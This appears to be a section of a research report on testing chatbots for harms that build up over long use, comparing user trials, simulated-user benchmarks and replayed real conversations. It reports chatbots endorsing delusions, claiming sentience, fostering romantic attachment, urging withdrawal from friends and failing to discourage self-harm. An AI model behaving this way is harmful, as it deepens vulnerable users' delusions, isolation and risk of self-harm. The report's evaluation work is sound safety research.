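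All the trials involved far less use than the cases in the lawsuits. The minimum use in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, ten minutes a day for three weeks, adds up to three and a half hours, slightly less than Adam Raine's alleged daily average in March 2025. People in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had at most 240 turns, while Ruth had about a thousand. The participants were also paid to take part and mostly discussed topics the researchers had chosen, so the trials provide little evidence about people who can't stop.

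### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial of 2,000 people can measure a small change in most of them, but it is nearly useless for detecting a severe harm that affects very few. Suppose a chatbot causes delusions in one user in 10,000 over four weeks, and all 2,000 people in the trial use it for that long. The expected number of cases is 0.2, so there would be no cases about 82% of the time. By the rule of three, seeing no cases would rule out only rates above about one in 670, which is 15 times the true rate.

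If a case did occur, nobody could tell from the trial whether the chatbot had caused it, because some people develop delusions without using one. The researchers would have to compare rates between two groups. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the rate without the chatbot and *p*₂ the rate with it. If the chatbot doubled the rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, each group would need about 235,000 people. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, 20 ten-minute conversations for everyone in both groups would cost nearly £19 million.

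Rare harms are even harder to detect when the volunteers are healthier than the general population. Someone who sleeps three hours a night is unlikely to sign up for a month of scheduled surveys and complete them all. If volunteers have a tenth of the general population's risk, the expected number of cases among 2,000 people falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an average can hide a harmed subgroup. If a warm chatbot worsened the emotional health of 1% of its users by two standard deviations and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is well within the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues reported, so their trial is compatible with serious harm to one user in a hundred.

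Li and colleagues note that subgroup analyses are often unreliable unless the trial was designed for them. Ibrahim and colleagues planned theirs in advance and found that the main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. This doesn't support the common assumption that lonely people are affected most, at least for mild effects in volunteers.

Small average effects could still matter for rare harms. If distress follows a bell curve and one person in 10,000 is beyond the point of crisis, a chatbot that moved everyone 0.2 standard deviations towards that point (*d* = 0.2) would raise the number to about 2.2 in 10,000. This assumes that the chatbot affects the most distressed people as much as everyone else, which the trials can't test because they include almost nobody near a crisis.

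### Enrolling vulnerable people

Severe harm would be less rare in a trial if researchers recruited people at high risk, such as those with a history of psychosis. They do recruit people with symptoms when they expect a chatbot to help. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy dialogues, with 210 adults who reported clinically significant depression, anxiety or disordered eating. For four weeks, the researchers gave 106 of them access and prompted them to use it daily.

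PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes a longer trial of 995 Israeli university students with mild to moderate distress. About a third of them used Kai, a platform with structured mental health exercises, for 12 weeks. At the end, they had lower anxiety than students in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). These products were built for treatment, so their results may not hold for a general-purpose chatbot. The trials are also too small to rule out rare harms.

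A trial designed to find harm faces a stricter ethical limit. Researchers can't give people prone to psychosis a chatbot that endorses delusions just to count how many get worse. Informed consent doesn't make this acceptable, especially if the harm would weaken a person's judgement about whether to continue. Researchers would also have to step in at the first clear signs of harm rather than wait for the final survey, so the trial would measure early distress and the effect of stepping in, not the full course of the harm.

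Even trials with healthy adults include safeguards that remove some of the danger they might otherwise measure. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm during every conversation, weekly information about their topics and a long debriefing at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations. Before the main trial, they changed the model's instructions to prevent this. That was the right decision for the participants, but it means the trial can't show what five days with the original version would have done.

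Trials could include people at higher risk without exposing them to anything new. Researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and randomly give half of them an extra safeguard, such as a limit on late-night use or a less agreeable version of the model. If that half slept better or saw more of their friends than the other half, the trial would show that ordinary use was doing some harm. It would still need a great many people to detect an effect on psychosis or suicide. It also could not test a version of the chatbot that was too dangerous to give to anyone, so developers have to test such versions with simulated users.

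## Can simulated users reveal the harm before release?

A language model can play a user who has stopped sleeping and believes he has found a hidden code, so no real person is harmed if the chatbot encourages him. A developer can also test old and new versions of the chatbot with the same simulated user hundreds of times. But most published studies of this kind simulate only one conversation at a time.

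### How a simulation works

Most simulations follow some version of the same procedure. A developer who wanted to simulate Ruth might go through these steps:

1. Write a persona: a bookkeeper who has just lost her job, sleeps badly and likes approval.
2. Choose a scenario, such as an evening when she is thinking of cancelling dinner with friends.
3. Run the conversation. One language model writes Ruth's messages and the chatbot under test replies.
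4. Update the persona's state. If Ruth cancelled the dinner, her loneliness might go from 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which changes what she writes next time.
5. Have an LLM judge (a language model with a written rubric) score the chatbot's replies.

Many studies leave out step 4 and stop after one conversation. But seventy turns in one session don't test the same thing as seventy turns over ten simulated days. In one session, the chatbot has access to everything Ruth has written so far, so the test can show whether its safeguards weaken as the context grows. Over ten days, the chatbot starts each day with little except what its memory feature has kept, and Ruth has changed since the day before. Only this kind of test can show whether the chatbot detects that she has now cancelled three dinners.

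The update in step 4 also limits what a simulation can prove. If the developer's rule makes Ruth lonelier after each sympathetic reply, she will get lonelier whether or not a real person would. The test can show how the chatbot treats someone who is withdrawing from her friends, but not that the chatbot made her withdraw.

### Thirty simulated days

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test that includes all five steps and lasts for 30 simulated days. The test is called TSJ, after its three modules, Theater, Stage and Judge. Shen, Li and colleagues tested six models in the role of companion products for four age groups, from children aged 3–6 to adults aged 19–29. Each age group had its own six risk dimensions, 24 in all. For the young adults, these included whether the chatbot encouraged them to make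 their own decisions and whether it helped them connect with other people.

For each dimension, the researchers wrote three personas, with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability. Six models, 24 dimensions and three personas give 432 trials, or 12,960 simulated days of up to seven turns each.

At the start of each simulated day, one language model drafts three possible scenes from templates, some meant to provoke the risk and others depicting ordinary daily life. A partly random process then picks one. Half the time it favours the scene that best fits the user's current impulses, and half the time it ignores them. Another model turns the user's psychological variables into an inner monologue, and a third writes the user's messages from it.

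At the end of the day, a "director" model reads the conversation and adjusts each variable:

new value = old value + change, kept between 0 and 1

The change can't exceed 0.2 in either direction in a day, so a child whose separation anxiety is 0.3 needs at least two days to reach 0.7. Another model summarises the day's events, and the next morning the tested chatbot receives the three stored memories most relevant to the new scene. This simulates repeated sessions with incomplete memory.

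GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and scores each day from 0 to 4. A 0 means the chatbot actively misled the user or crossed a clear boundary, a 2 means it was vague or evasive, and a 4 means it kept a clear boundary and gave good guidance. When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge looks back for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off the days they occurred. This makes it one of the few attempts to score replies by their later effects. For example, a chatbot might go along with a child's hostile remark on day 2, which looks acceptable until the same theme leads to an openly harmful reply on day 5.

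### The retention curve

Shen and colleagues wanted to know how often a chatbot that starts out safe stays that way. For each trial, they averaged the scores from day 1 to day *t* and checked whether this average was at least as high as the score on day 1. The retention curve is the percentage of trials that pass this check:

*R*ₜ = 100 × (number of trials where (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₜ) / *t* ≥ *s*₁) / (number of trials)

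Here *s*ₜ is the score on day *t*. The area under the curve is its average height over the month:

area = (1/29) × sum of (*R*ₜ + *R*ₜ₊₁)/2 for *t* = 1 to 29

An area of 100 would mean that no trial's average ever fell below its starting score. The areas for the three personas were far lower, at 56.5 for high vulnerability, 52.9 for moderate and 53.6 for low. The models also differed:

| Model | Trials retained at day 30 | Area under the curve |
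|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 50.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 48.6% | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 51.4% | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 60.7 |

After day 20, the average curve fell only another 1.39 percentage points. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 turns.

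### Would the curve fall anyway?

The curve starts at 100% by definition, because on day 1 the average is simply the day-1 score. After that it would fall even if the chatbot never got any worse. Suppose a chatbot scores 4 on half of all days and 2 on the other half, in random order, from the beginning of the month to the end. Half of its trials start with a 4. In those trials, the average drops below 4 on the first day that scores a 2 and can never recover, because 4 is the highest possible score. Trials that start with a 2 always pass. The expected curve is

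*R*ₜ = 100 × (0.5 + 0.5^*t*)

which gives 75% on day 2, 53% on day 5 and about 50% from day 10 onwards. The area under it is 52.6, almost the same as the 52.9 for the moderately vulnerable persona. If the scores were fine-grained enough never to tie, the expected curve would drop straight to 50% on day 2, and the area would be about 51. An area in the low fifties is therefore no evidence of decline.

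The curve can also end well below 50% without the chatbot becoming less safe. A chatbot that scored 4 on 60% of days and 2 on the rest would end the month at 40%, with an area of 44. Its average score is safer than that of the chatbot in the previous example (3.2 instead of 3.0), yet it looks worse on this measure because more of its trials start at the top score, where the only possible change is a drop.

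The published results by age look much like this. The groups with the highest average scores have the smallest areas:

| Age of simulated user | Average safety score (0–4) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 19–29 | 2.64 | 56.1 |
| 3–6 | 2.91 | 55.3 |
| 7–13 | 3.17 | 54.5 |
| 14–18 | 3.17 | 51.3 |

Shen and colleagues interpret the low figure for adolescents as a sign that their risks build up through repeated, relationship-like conversation. They may be right, but a group that starts with good scores also has further to fall. Similarly, GPT-5 had the best overall safety of the six models and the second-lowest retention at day 30. Emotional dependence had some of the worst scores and a fairly large area, which the researchers take to mean that the risk is visible early. Scores that start low and have little room to drop would also produce a fairly large area.

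The levelling-off near day 20 is also partly an effect of the measure, because each new score changes a running average less as the days accumulate. The curve could therefore be flat while the chatbot was getting worse. If day 1 scores 3 and day 2 scores 0, the average falls to 1.5, but after 20 days averaging 3, a 0 lowers it only to 2.86. A trial that started with a 3, averaged 3.2 over the first 20 days and then averaged 2.7 over the last ten would finish with an average of 3.03 and still count as retained.

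The simplest random examples flatten out by about day 10, but the average TSJ curve kept falling until about day 20, and the curve for adolescents fell for longer. A slow decline in safety would explain this, but so would trials whose average hovers near the starting score and happens to dip below it late in the month.

The differences between models are also weak evidence. Each of the six models had only 72 trials, one for every combination of persona and dimension, so the gap between the best and worst, 40 retained trials against 27, could easily have arisen by chance.

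A simpler test for decline would compare the average score in the first five days with the average in the last five. Repeating the trials with the user's psychological state held fixed would then show whether changes in that state caused any decline. Shen and colleagues instead report averages for the whole month, which are more reliable than their other results because they don't depend on a single starting day.

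The two lowest averages were both for young adults, at 1.92 for encouraging them to make their own decisions and 2.06 for helping them connect with other people. All six models were weak at helping users connect, even with the least vulnerable persona. Scores for behavioural safety, which includes crisis response and blocking interpersonal harm, averaged above 3. For adolescents testing the limits of intimacy with the chatbot, every model did worst with the moderately vulnerable of the three personas, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards that gradual testing doesn't.

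These averages matter for longitudinal harm even if no chatbot got worse during the month. Ruth's chatbot didn't get worse between week one and week six. It was vaguely supportive every day, and a steady score of 2 on connecting her with other people would describe it well.

### Many kinds of user, one conversation each

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, reports a test of nine chatbots that covers a wider range of mental health problems in much less simulated time. The preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), describes the design, called SIM-VAIL. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting permission to do something risky or becoming close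 to the chatbot. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Nothing carried over from one conversation to the next, so SIM-VAIL does not simulate use across sessions.

The loops in the preprint's title are patterns in which ordinary support reinforces a particular illness. For example, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a door handle could have contaminated her, the chatbot reassures her, and the relief makes her more likely to ask again. The same reassurance would not harm most people. In the tests, simulated users with this disorder generally received some of the least concerning replies, except when they also wanted closeness with the chatbot or were planning something risky. A developer who gave these users only one aim could easily have missed this difference.

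Risk rose fastest from turn to turn with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Part of that rise may have come from the model playing the user, which had instructions to probe for failures and may have pushed harder as the conversation went on. But that model could also end a conversation once it had found a failure, which removed some of the worst conversations from the later turns and may have hidden part of the increase. In one group of conversations, the chatbot's behaviour got worse and then recovered, so a test that scored only the last reply would have recorded them as safe.

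*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 real cases instead of clinical categories. There were three cases each of addiction to a chatbot, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the AI had done and what had followed, then wrote 2,160 variations with users of different ages, genders and incomes. It also wrote all the users' messages in advance, taking each user through the clinical stages of the condition from early signs to crisis. Four models supplied the replies, for a total of 157,054 turns.

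These stories are set over weeks, but each takes place in one continuous context, so only the simulated user's messages show time passing. A simulated child called Mia says "You remembered Olive's name yesterday!" when the chatbot mentions her puppy, and later she is too tired to follow her maths lesson. The chatbot never has to deal with a real gap between days, and it has no memory feature that might fail.

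Because the messages were fixed, all four models faced the same user, which makes the comparison between them fairer. But their replies couldn't affect Mia. If a chatbot had persuaded her to tell her mother what was going on, she would still have been shaking and crying over the chatbot at stage 4. A fixed script can't reproduce the feedback loop that seems, from the logs, to occur in real delusional spirals.

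GPT-5-mini classified 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. Its input for each reply included the user's message and an outline of the story, but not the earlier conversation, so it could not detect a pattern of individually harmless replies. Its classifications do allow a comparison of how the models handled each stage. GPT-5 made things worse in 20.8% of its replies at the first stage and only 6.9% at the fourth. Gemma and Llama also gave a larger share of helpful replies as the condition progressed to the fourth stage, but both did worse at the fifth, which only the homicide stories had.

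Longer conversations don't always produce worse replies. A model may do better late in a conversation because the user has finally said something that it recognises as a crisis. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) similarly concludes that short tests can underestimate the danger of some models and miss improvements in others as the conversation goes on. Weak early replies are a serious problem for a developer trying to prevent harm that emerges over long use, because that is when a different reply would have the most time to help.

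Several of the same researchers have since built a larger collection of tests. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The worst results were for learning and skill development, where the models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. The tests measure replies that might lead to a gradual loss of skill, but not the loss itself.

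### Testing the product people use

All of these studies sent messages to a bare model or to one given simulated product instructions. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, May 2026) tested the Replika app itself. The researchers wrote nine personas, including some with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. They opened paid accounts for the personas and used software to type their messages into the website, so the test included whatever memory, filters and hidden instructions the product had.

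A new companion account may behave differently from one with a history. The researchers therefore had each persona chat with Replika about family, work and hobbies for 40 exchanges before raising the risky topics. They then ran scenarios of up to 15 turns each on the same account, so the history carried over from one scenario to the next. This is closer to repeated use than SIM-VAIL's method. But earlier conversations did not change the personas, and the researchers did not measure whether Replika's replies changed over weeks.

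Researchers collected 1,674 exchanges with Replika and classified 15.2% of its replies as harmful. More than nine in ten replies supported or echoed what the user had said. When a persona stated an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of these supportive replies were harmful.

None of Replika's replies were harmful in scenarios about active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9% were harmful when a depressed persona was withdrawing from other people. One reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A developer who tested only the suicide scenarios would have concluded that Replika was safe for depressed users, even though it was encouraging them to rely on it instead of their friends. The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, with 1,586 exchanges, and 35.7% of the replies were harmful.

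Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has run the largest of these tests. Its report of 31 August 2026 covers 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations. These contained just over a million messages in total, an average of about ten turns per conversation. Like SIM-VAIL, the study covers single conversations, not repeated sessions.

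According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic by scanning chats from a set period and giving Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations. Transluce also worked with more than 30 clinical experts to choose 14 behaviours for the automated judges to look for.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, while the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69–82%. Developers had already withdrawn these older models from their consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and the results don't show exactly what app users experienced. For models still in the apps, Transluce found that the consumer version was not generally safer than the API version, apart from banners directing people to help.

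The remaining problems tended to appear when the model treated the user's situation as a practical task. A newer model would rarely endorse suicide but might still help write a story clearly about the user's own death. Axios reports that good and bad behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply, as when a model urges the user to seek support and then supplies the text anyway. Transluce's judges look for each behaviour separately, so they can record both, whereas a single score from safe to unsafe would hide one of them.

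### What a developer could learn before release

A simulation is most useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. If the old version reinforced a delusion in 10% of conversations and the new one in 15%, about 680 conversations with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of a rare harm in real people could need about 235,000 people in each group. The simulation can be much smaller because a bad reply to a vulnerable user is far more common than a severe harm, and because every simulated user can be vulnerable.

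Running 20 personas 34 times each also gives 680 conversations, but a developer may learn little from them about a twenty-first persona. Testing many different personas a few times each would be better.

Changing one thing at a time can also reveal the mechanism. For example, a developer could simulate a month with memory on and again with it off, keeping the persona and scenes the same. If the chatbot encouraged withdrawal only when memory was on, the developer would know what to fix. Trials with real people can make the same comparison, as the Google DeepMind trial did for five days, but they can't do so with someone who is becoming psychotic.

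Simulated users are just as useful for checking a fix. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a small experiment in which chatbots talking with a delusional user received an instruction at the fourth turn to be honest. They pushed back, then agreed again within a few turns once the user resumed the original story. A developer who checked only the next reply would have thought the fix had worked. In the simulations built from Reddit posts, by contrast, the chatbot received a warning at every turn, and delusional language declined. This suggests a safeguard may have to act throughout a conversation, although Luthra ran most of the tests on a single model.

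None of these tests can give the rate of harm among real users. That rate depends on three things for each type of user:

rate = sum over all types of (share of users of that type) × (chance of a harmful pattern of replies) × (chance that the pattern harms such a user)

A simulation can estimate the middle term, but only for the types of user that somebody thought to include. Usage data might give a rough idea of the share of users of each type, and the last term has to come from studies of people. Transluce's 2–36% therefore doesn't estimate how many people a new model will make delusional, because every simulated user was already in crisis and the test counted replies rather than cases of illness.

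Even so, a developer can learn much more from 30 simulated days than from a single reply. If a simulated Ruth cancelled dinner every Friday and the chatbot called it a reasonable choice each time, the developer would see the pattern before any customer did. The developer could then change the model so that the chatbot asked about her friends after the second cancellation, and simulate the same month again.

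## How well do simulations and replayed conversations predict real harm?

A bad result in a simulated month of chatbot use predicts real harm only if the chatbot would treat real users the same way and that treatment would hurt them. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce separates these two questions in an online comment posted as jsteinhardt. He would use simulations to measure how often a model behaves in a given way, and would use psychology research, long-term studies and expert judgement to learn how that behaviour affects people. He would also use long-term studies to check that the two answers combine as expected.

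An error in either answer weakens the prediction. Suppose models' test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with how they behave towards real users, and this behaviour has a correlation of 0.2 with later harm. If the test predicts harm only through behaviour, the correlation between scores and harm is

0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

A developer could therefore have a good test of a chatbot's behaviour and still learn little about harm. The trials with real users suggest that behaviour is only weakly linked to harm for the average volunteer over a few weeks, but the link may be much stronger for someone close to a manic episode.

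### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

A simulated user only needs to be realistic enough to get the same behaviour from the chatbot as a real person would.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations, 62 of them about mental health, summarised what each user was trying to do, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models instructed to play a user wrote between 309 and 2,102, depending on the model and the instructions. These models also revealed more about themselves, praised the chatbot more and usually made fewer writing mistakes than real users.

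More detailed instructions made the simulated users less realistic in how much they disclosed. When the researchers replaced "a human user" with a specific persona, such as an adult who has just learned they have diabetes, all three models they tried differed more from real users on this measure. Tests of chatbots with vulnerable users rely on personas at least that detailed.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. They scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, averaging six measures. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators gave all their information at the start and seldom showed frustration. When the customer-service agent made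 a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. The agent succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

Training a model on real users' messages can make it a more realistic simulator in some settings but not in others. One such model, UserLM, came closest to real users on most of the measures that Liu and colleagues used, although some of their test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. In the customer-service tasks, however, it scored 62.0, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

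Other research is similarly divided. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises a growing number of studies in which general-purpose models were too predictable, cooperative and well organised to stand in for people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute when the user has a set task.

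These faults could bias a safety test in either direction. A simulated Ruth might say in her first message that she has lost her job, can't sleep and feels alone, while the real Ruth mentions each in a different week. The simulation gives the chatbot a better chance to notice the danger, so the chatbot looks safer than it is. A cooperative simulated user might also abandon a delusion after one sensible reply, which a person with psychosis rarely does. But a simulated user told to provoke failures may press harder than a real person would, making the chatbot look more dangerous than it is.

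Basing simulated users on real histories can make them more realistic. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built personas from at least six months of chatbot conversations donated by each of 22 people. They simulated 60 sessions per run and, in most runs, inserted a crisis halfway through. In a blind check using five users' data, reviewers judged 87.9% of simulated messages faithful to the persona, compared with 88.0% of the users' real messages.

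A simulation can have realistic individual messages but an unrealistic course of events. Min and colleagues wrote the crises themselves, and when a simulated user later returned to the subject, they randomly chose, with fixed odds, whether that user was recovering, stuck or ambivalent. The simulations could show that the chatbot often gave advice before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled, but not whether better advice would have helped the user recover.

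### What SIM-VAIL's reviewers questioned

Whether simulated users respond realistically also came up in the peer review of SIM-VAIL, the test in which simulated users with various mental health problems talked to nine chatbots. The journal published the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*.

One reviewer argued that rising risk over a conversation does not prove that user and chatbot are reinforcing each other, since a chatbot might get worse whatever the user wrote. In response, the researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation, rewrote either that reply or the user message before it to be calmer, and let the conversation continue. Rewriting the user message made the chatbot's reply much less concerning. Rewriting the chatbot's reply lowered the concern score of the next reply by 0.68 points on a ten-point scale, and of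 the fifth by 0.42.

The chatbots were therefore responding to both the user's messages and their own earlier replies. Whether the chatbots changed the users matters more for predicting harm, but there is much less evidence that they did. After a safer reply, the simulated users pursued their aims only slightly less forcefully. The researchers acknowledge that this result is hard to interpret because they had instructed the simulated users to keep pressing, and that a conclusive answer would require more realistic simulated users.

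The same reviewer noted that some real users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, while SIM-VAIL stops at ten turns. The reviewer also questioned the researchers' decision to carry the last score forward to turn ten when a conversation ended early. When the researchers continued those conversations instead, the average score rose by only 0.23 points. This answers the second objection, but it doesn't show what happens in much longer conversations.

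After another reviewer objected that the study relied on simulated users and automated scoring without enough human checking, the researchers recruited 27 doctors to rate individual exchanges. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* reports that the doctors judged the user's message broadly plausible or genuine in 80% of ratings and clearly artificial in only 1%. But they saw one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't judge whether the user was getting worse at a realistic speed. They also couldn't detect differences that appear only across many conversations, such as simulated users being too talkative on average.

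### SimAI and psychological networks

In *SimAI* (November 2026), Li, Narang and colleagues proposed a way to make a simulated user's reactions follow from a model of that person's psychology. They represent each user as a network whose nodes are thoughts, emotions, behaviours, physical sensations and outside events. Arrows show which of these cause or reinforce others.

Ruth's network might have an arrow from losing her job to sleeping badly, and another from sleeping badly to chatting late at night. Late chats might lead to cancelled dinners, cancelled dinners to loneliness, and loneliness to more late chats. Some arrows start out hidden. For example, Ruth may not realise that cancelling dinner makes her lonelier. A question from the chatbot could bring that connection into the conversation and change her next messages.

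SimAI uses two language models. The Observer turns a description of a person into a network, and the Actor uses that network to write the person's messages. During training, the Observer also reconstructs the network from the finished conversation. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more training favours that way of writing. The researchers used GPT-5 to expand 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 profiles.

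Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile, then interviewed SimAI and three older simulators playing that patient, for 15 minutes each. SimAI scored highest for authenticity, averaging 4.60 out of 5. One participant praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure", as a portrayal of severe depression. That suggests it is less prone than other simulators to sounding too articulate. It did worse at staying in role, scoring 3.87 compared with 4.47 for the best of the others.

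The researchers then used 42 SimAI users to test three chatbots in long conversations. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

The training method rewards the Actor for matching the network, even if the network is wrong. If the Observer wrongly infers that Ruth's loneliness makes her avoid the chatbot, a perfect Actor will reproduce that mistake. The Actor also learned its initial style from conversations between a simulated patient and a simulated therapist, not from real people using a chatbot. Li and colleagues say that the approach still needs validation against data from people followed over time. SimAI might fix the problem of simulated users who never react to the chatbot, but nobody yet knows whether its users react as real people do.

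### Replaying real conversations

A replay test gives a new model the opening of a real past conversation, rather than one with an invented user, and scores the model's next reply. The most detailed example for delusions is *DelusionEval*, published in August 2026. It uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm, all taken from the logs used in the research on delusional spirals.

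The test works as follows:

1. The researchers divided the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages.
2. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, they looked for stretches where the behaviour was common. They checked the candidates by hand and kept up to 50 per behaviour.
3. They gave the new model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write a reply.
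4. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scored that reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and a cut-off turned the score into a yes or no.
5. They discarded the new reply, restored the original one, and repeated the process at the user's next message.

A model's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that the judge marked yes. The table shows four of the behaviours. Discouraging self-harm is the only one where a higher score is better.

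| Source of replies | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
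| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |

Some of the newest models tested, which date from spring 2026, are far better than GPT-4o, but progress has been uneven. The rate of the four behaviours that the researchers group as delusional rose from 32.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. A model can also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic of all, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies scored for this.

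The researchers also measured the effect of a longer conversation history. With the standard histories, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the failure rate rose to 41.1%. A developer who tested only the standard histories would have underestimated the failure rate in the longer conversations by more than a quarter.

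The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the self-harm histories came from only six people. The longer test was also limited to conversations with 350 earlier messages, and these conversations may have been harder from the start.

Part of the effect of length might come from the chatbot staying consistent with its own earlier replies, which was the strongest influence in the analysis of the delusional logs. The researchers therefore accounted for how often each behaviour had already appeared in the conversation. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy.

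### Two limits of replay tests

As in the simulations with prewritten messages, the new model's reply never changes what the user says next. If, in a replay of Ruth's sixth week, a new model suggested that she show her business plan to her sister, Ruth's next message would still be a reply to the original chatbot, which had praised the plan.

A replay test could make a good model look worse than it is, because the model has to continue from dozens of bad replies that it might never have given, and it gets no credit for conversations it would have turned around. The test could also make a model look better than it is, because a real user who met resistance might argue until the model gave in. Replay therefore measures how a model handles a situation that an older chatbot helped to create, but not how often the new model would end up there.

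The other limit is that, for 14 of the 16 behaviours, the researchers chose histories because the original replies were bad. Replies vary by chance, so a stretch with unusually many bad ones will probably contain fewer if the same model tries again. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random. If researchers keep only the stretches of ten replies with at least eight endorsements, the original endorsement rate will average 82%. If they run the same chatbot again on those histories, the rate will average 50%, even though the chatbot hasn't improved.

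GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, and 86.2% of the original replies showed delusional behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, 50.3% of its replies did. Its rates of sycophancy and of romantic or friendly attachment also fell by nearly half.

The researchers expected a fall because of how they had chosen the histories, but they suggest that the replay setup may also have contributed. The original conversations took place in a product with hidden instructions and possibly memory from other chats, while the replay test had neither. If those features made GPT-4o worse, the test underestimates how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

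GPT-4o's rerun is a fairer baseline than the original replies. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour is 70.6 percentage points lower than the rate in the original replies, but only 34.7 points lower than the rate in the rerun. Even the comparison with the rerun may favour newer models, because the histories mostly capture situations that GPT-4o handled badly and may not expose a new model's different weaknesses. OpenAI checked GPT-5.4 by replacing the last reply in a sample of real conversations. This avoids selecting for bad replies, but the user still can't respond to the new reply.

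### How far can LLM judges be trusted?

Simulations and replay tests both rely on LLM judges, which make mistakes. On human-labelled messages covering the 16 behaviours in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority 79.8% of the time. About 59% agreement would be expected by chance, so its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51.

People disagree about these replies too. In the check on SIM-VAIL, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with a doctor's, while two doctors who rated the same exchange had a correlation of only 0.41. If the doctors' errors were independent, the judge's correlation with the average view of a very large panel of doctors would be about

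0.49 / √0.41 = 0.77

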